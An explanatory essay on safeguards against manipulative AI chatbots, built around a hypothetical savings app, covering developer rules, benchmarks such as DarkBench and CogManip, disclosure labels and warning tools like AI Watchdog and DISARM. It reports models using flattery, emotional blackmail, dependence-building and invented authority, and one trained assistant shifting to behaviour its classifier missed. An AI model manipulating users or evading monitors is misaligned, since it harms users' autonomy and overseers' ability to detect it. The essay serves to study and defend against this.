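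The weakness of human ratings is the most serious of these, because flattery works on raters as well as customers. Classifiers are more practical. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers to detect fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, and that 80 labelled examples can be enough for some safety tasks. But a model trained to avoid what a classifier detects may switch to behaviour the classifier misses, as the booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues did.

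### The rules that developers publish

Penny's makers would probably build it on another company's model, so the model developer's rules matter too. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". That version also discourages the assistant from isolating users or making them emotionally reliant on it, and bars it from treating OpenAI's revenue as a goal in its own right.

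Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) permits Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a warning sign. Reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also encouraging them to find other sources of support.

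This standard for reliance resembles Tarsney's and has the same difficulty, because somebody has to guess what the user would endorse. The constitution mostly relies on the model's judgement here instead of fixed rules. Anthropic argues that rules applied rigidly can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated, though it accepts that they make a model more predictable and easier to test. The constitution also acknowledges that firm commitments make more sense where their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate. Cancelling a subscription seems to be such a case, since the company gains from every exception and the customer loses very little from an inflexible rule.

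Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders check its behaviour against them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model follows them. OpenAI's specification already warned against sycophancy when the company released an update in April 2025 that made its model flatter users.

### Taking some decisions away from the model

Some safeguards work best in ordinary software. If Penny's makers put a "Cancel" button on the account page and connect it directly to the billing system, the model can't interfere with it, however it was trained. When a customer types that she wants to leave, the software can show the same button in the chat, with a line of fixed text about what she has paid off and what Penny costs. The model might still plead with her to stay in its next message, so the software should stop it from replying until she has pressed the button or asked another question.

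Goodbyes need looser rules, because a fixed farewell would be cold after an hour's conversation about a bereavement. The model can write its own farewell, as long as it doesn't ask a question or promise something interesting. The wellbeing app Flourish shows that this is feasible. The rule will sometimes block a useful reminder, so designers could make an exception for things the user has asked the app to remember, such as a dentist appointment the next day.

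A rule against AI systems claiming to have feelings is easy to write. It would allow "That sounds exhausting," which is about the user, but not "I've been lying awake worrying about you," which is false. A budgeting app could follow this rule and be just as useful. In a companion app, the rule would spoil role-play that adults have knowingly chosen, so a sensible limit would let characters have feelings within the story but not use them to influence users' decisions about money or whether to leave.

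Labelling advertising inside the reply is a weak safeguard, as the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed. It is safer to keep sponsors' wishes out of the model's instructions and put the advertisement in a separate box.

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, suggest that ease of use is part of the problem, because chatbots are so smooth and familiar that people stop noticing they are dealing with a machine. They propose adding friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and think, as a subject for research, but haven't tested it.

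### How benchmarks score manipulation

Before releasing the new Penny, its makers will want to know whether it manipulates people. They can test this with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a method of scoring the answers. *DarkBench* (2025) has 660 prompts, each giving a model an opportunity to use one of six dark patterns. These include flattery, favouring the developer's own products, fostering a sense of friendship to keep the user, and "sneaking", such as changing the meaning of a text when the user only asked for a rewording. Other language models judge whether each reply contains the pattern.

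DarkBench found dark patterns in about 48% of replies across 14 models. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. The models are now at least a year and a half old, so the percentages describe a past generation. DarkBench also acknowledges that its choice of patterns and prompts may reflect its creators' views. Each test is a single prompt and reply, so the benchmark doesn't measure anything that builds up over a conversation.

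*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four-turn conversations. Its 1,000 situations each involved somebody who wanted advice or support, for example on choosing between savings products. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, and the model under test played the assistant. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, reading both the assistant's replies and its written reasoning. It scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, for a maximum total of 150.

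Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Flattering feedback was among the most frequent tactics. Flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations, perhaps because ordinary safety training already penalises it. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence mostly appeared in later turns, where a single-prompt test would miss them.

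Yue and colleagues also changed the assistant's instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they told it to pursue a particular result, such as keeping the user talking, the two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither instruction much changed how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 affected the simulated user. A good standing instruction is therefore worth having on some models, although companies can also write instructions that increase manipulation.

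### Why counting tactics is not enough

A benchmark score may not be a reliable measure of danger, even when it correlates strongly with users' behavior. In CogManip, simulated users' resistance fell as the total score rose, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would mean that one fell exactly in step as the other rose). However, GPT-4o both simulated the users and judged the conversations, so the correlation may partly reflect how that model portrays manipulation. The correlation was also calculated from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations do.

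In CogManip, the most common tactics were not the most damaging. Each extra point for faking authority was associated with a drop of 0.126 in resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.033 for flattering feedback. If a model halved its total score by flattering people less but still occasionally made up an expert, it could still be dangerous.

The link between tactics and influence is even weaker with real people, as the DeepMind study found for appeals to fear and guilt. Flat descriptions of rival titles helped chatbots sell sponsored books, but no list of manipulative phrases would include them. A phrase on such a list may also be harmless, for example when a user has asked his coach to nag him.

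Automated judges also make mistakes, perhaps most often when judging manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested how well models from 2024 and earlier recognised different kinds of harm. On average, the models were right about physical harm 84.3% of the time, but about harm to people's autonomy only 71.4%.

A test before release should therefore measure both what the model does and what happens to people. For Penny, it might go like this:

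1. Simulated customers hold long conversations with the new version. Some are suggestible or lonely, and some try to leave. A judge model marks suspected tactics, and people check a sample of its decisions.
2. The company randomly assigns volunteers among its real customers to the new version or a plain one. The plain version has the same facts, but its makers have neither trained nor instructed it to keep customers.
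3. The team compares what the two groups did, such as how much they saved and how many cancelled.
4. A week later, customers see what the new version left out and say whether they stand by their decisions.

The company should decide in advance which results would stop the release, because a bad result is easy to explain away once the launch date is near.

The simulated customers are necessary because a trial with real customers could easily miss an effect on a small, suggestible group. Suppose that 30% of customers who ask to cancel change their minds with the plain version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,400 such customers in each group. Now suppose that the new version affects only the most suggestible 2%, of whom 80% change their minds instead of 30%. The overall figure rises only to 31%, and the team would need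 about 33,000 customers in each group to detect the change. The team can simulate as many suggestible customers as it likes, although nobody can be sure that they behave like real ones.

Even this would miss effects that take months to appear. Narwane and colleagues recommend audits that follow people's use over time instead of screenshots, with measures that could show when someone is becoming dependent.

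### What disclosure does

The easiest safeguard is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, as several laws now require. On its own, this seems to do almost nothing to reduce persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. Of those who got the label, 97.8% remembered it correctly, so few had overlooked it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

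This is unsurprising if most people already know what a chatbot is, and the label doesn't show them what the chatbot is trying to achieve. The same research found that disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade did reduce its influence. Telling Penny's customers that its maker earns £6 for every month they stay is therefore much more useful than telling them that Penny is an AI.

Tarsney would go a good deal further with what he calls "extreme transparency". Anyone who publishes or sends AI-generated text would have to disclose three things:

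- which version of which model produced it;
- what prompt the model received;
- what the model originally wrote, before anyone edited it.

AI-generated text could carry a code that people scan to see the prompt, the original output and the model that produced it. The prompt would show whether somebody had asked the model to mislead, and the original output would show whether a campaign had quoted it selectively. Knowing which model was used would let testers connect a misleading message with others from the same source.

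This rule would have exposed Penny's instructions if they had told it to express disappointment when customers cancelled. But if Penny had learned to plead during training, because pleading had made earlier customers stay, its prompt might look innocent. The rule is also hard to enforce. Tarsney notes that it may be impossible to hide so much information in the wording of a few sentences, so he would prefer that AI companies keep records of what their models produce. That could work while a few companies run the most capable models, but it works much less well now that anyone can download a good model and run it privately.

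Few customers would read a long prompt in any case. Tarsney's second proposal is to have other AI systems do the checking. These *defensive systems* would examine AI-generated statements and add the context readers need. If Penny told Maya that customers who stay for a year save twice as much, a defensive system might add that careful savers may simply be more likely to stay. It could also track which models and companies regularly mislead people.

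Developers could train such a system by rewarding it for notes that move people towards the conclusions they reach after long investigation. This is expensive, but developers would only need to do it about once per generation of models. Governments could require the notes, companies could agree to them as an industry standard, or a charity could offer them as a browser extension.

Tarsney calls this "minimal paternalism", because it adds information and bans nothing. He thinks it would be worrying if a government or big company attached critical notes only to content it disliked, so he would attach them to all AI-generated content. The system would also have to be accurate and politically neutral. People would have to keep reading the notes too, which may be the hardest condition to meet, since people tend to stop noticing warnings they see all the time.

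### A barking dog and a set of labels

In 2026, two research teams built warning tools of roughly this kind and tested them on people.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, put an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate model checked each message, and when it flagged a possible dark pattern, the dog barked and the user saw a short prompt to think again. The team tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers put a dark pattern in ten of the chatbot's 28 messages, and participants made a decision after each one of the ten. For example, the chatbot called one hotel "a boutique gem" and described another in one plain sentence, although the first was more expensive and had worse reviews.

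Each of the five groups had 30 people. All participants could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged the steering messages |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Barking dog, with a prompt they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
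| Barking dog, with a prompt they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. Half of the people who got no warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable one. The team had expected the compulsory written answer to work best, on the theory that people resist better when they have to think. It showed no clear benefit, possibly because writing took attention away from the message.

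The experiment was small, and participants didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it. "Following the steer" also includes some fairly innocent behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion that came with a compliment. The monitor gave about four false alarms per person, and the figures cover only decisions where the chatbot was steering, so they don't show whether the barking also put people off good suggestions.

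Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed tool on 488 Americans. Each person asked a chatbot about a subject on which they had no firm opinion. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky choices. In the DISARM group, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each suspect reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click to see the suspect phrase, the tactic's name and its possible aim, and could open a summary laid out like a nutrition label.

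People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and thought its advice was more biased.

This is a large effect, but DISARM had an advantage that no real product would have. Its labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic and aim chosen before each reply. The team had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than expected by chance. AI Watchdog's monitor did better, matching the researchers' script about 80% of the time, but its five dark patterns were much more obvious than DISARM's 17 tactics. A tool that works only on blatant manipulation would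 still have flagged Penny's plea, but it would probably have missed a quiet bias towards one of two funds.

The experiment also did not show anyone DISARM's warnings beside an honest chatbot. Warnings that lower trust in bad advice may therefore lower trust in good advice too, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", in which an interface that labels each manipulative reply may suggest that it is safe to carry on when it would be best to close the app.

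### Noticing is not the same as resisting

In the AI Watchdog experiment, the warning that changed people's decisions didn't make them better at spotting dark patterns. Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a steering message, and the groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been. People given either of the two briefings flagged somewhat more messages, but their decisions didn't change significantly. People who were good at recognising misinformation flagged slightly more messages but followed the chatbot's steering about as often as everyone else.

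The type of message mattered in a similar way. People flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them. They were most suspicious when the chatbot claimed to remember an experience it couldn't have had, such as the smell of bread, but they flagged only 14% of these messages and still followed 73% of the suggestions.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate problems. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because with 30 people per group only large differences would show up, and some people may have noticed a dark pattern without flagging it. DISARM also both raised suspicion and reduced influence, though people's opinions of the chatbot changed more than their intention to act on its advice. When people argued back, they disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as its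 motives. In 40% of their messages, they didn't resist.

If the two problems are separate, teaching people to recognise manipulation won't be enough, and a company can't defend a manipulative product by saying its users know they are being manipulated. Penny's makers should then judge a warning by what customers do, not by whether they can name the tactic.

A monitor brings its own dangers. It has to read every message, and in a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. It could also work out which users are easiest to steer, and a dishonest company would want that information. The team therefore wants such tools to run on the user's own device, although its prototype didn't, and wants independent auditors to check them. A monitor can also be a form of covert influence if it changes people's decisions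 without their noticing.

### What the safeguards cost

Companies can object that these measures will make their products colder, less useful or less profitable. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that people often want persuasion, for instance from coaches and weight-loss programmes, and a chatbot that never pushed anyone would serve them badly. The safeguards above still allow a chatbot to push users who have asked for it and can stop it.

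The evidence mostly suggests that designers can add these safeguards without making a chatbot seem much less warm. Labelling a chatbot as AI changed how warmly people felt about it by less than about five points out of 100, if at all. A company can also remove flattery and keep a friendly tone, since the harm that Cheng and colleagues found did not depend on warmth.

A model can also be useful without being manipulative. Yue and colleagues compared their results with a public leaderboard on which people vote for the replies they prefer. Of the five highest-rated models in their test, four were also the most manipulative. The exception, GPT-5.4, was rated second, only 24 points behind the leader at 1,468. One exception doesn't show that the combination is easy or cheap to achieve.

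Candour probably does make a chatbot less appealing, since people in the same experiments preferred one that took their side. Warnings are worse, at least for the company whose product triggers them. People with DISARM rated the chatbot as less capable and its advice as less helpful, which is a good reason not to expect companies to use such tools against their own products.

The effect on revenue depends on the safeguard. The experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues suggest that dropping pleas and guilt trips may cost companies little, while dropping teasers means users spend less time with the product, with no obvious benefit in return. Keeping sponsors out of the answers could cost even more, given how well the chatbots in the book experiment sold sponsored titles. Penny's makers could afford to remove its pleas. If they depended on commission from banks, they would find it much harder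 to give up biased recommendations, especially while their competitors kept them.
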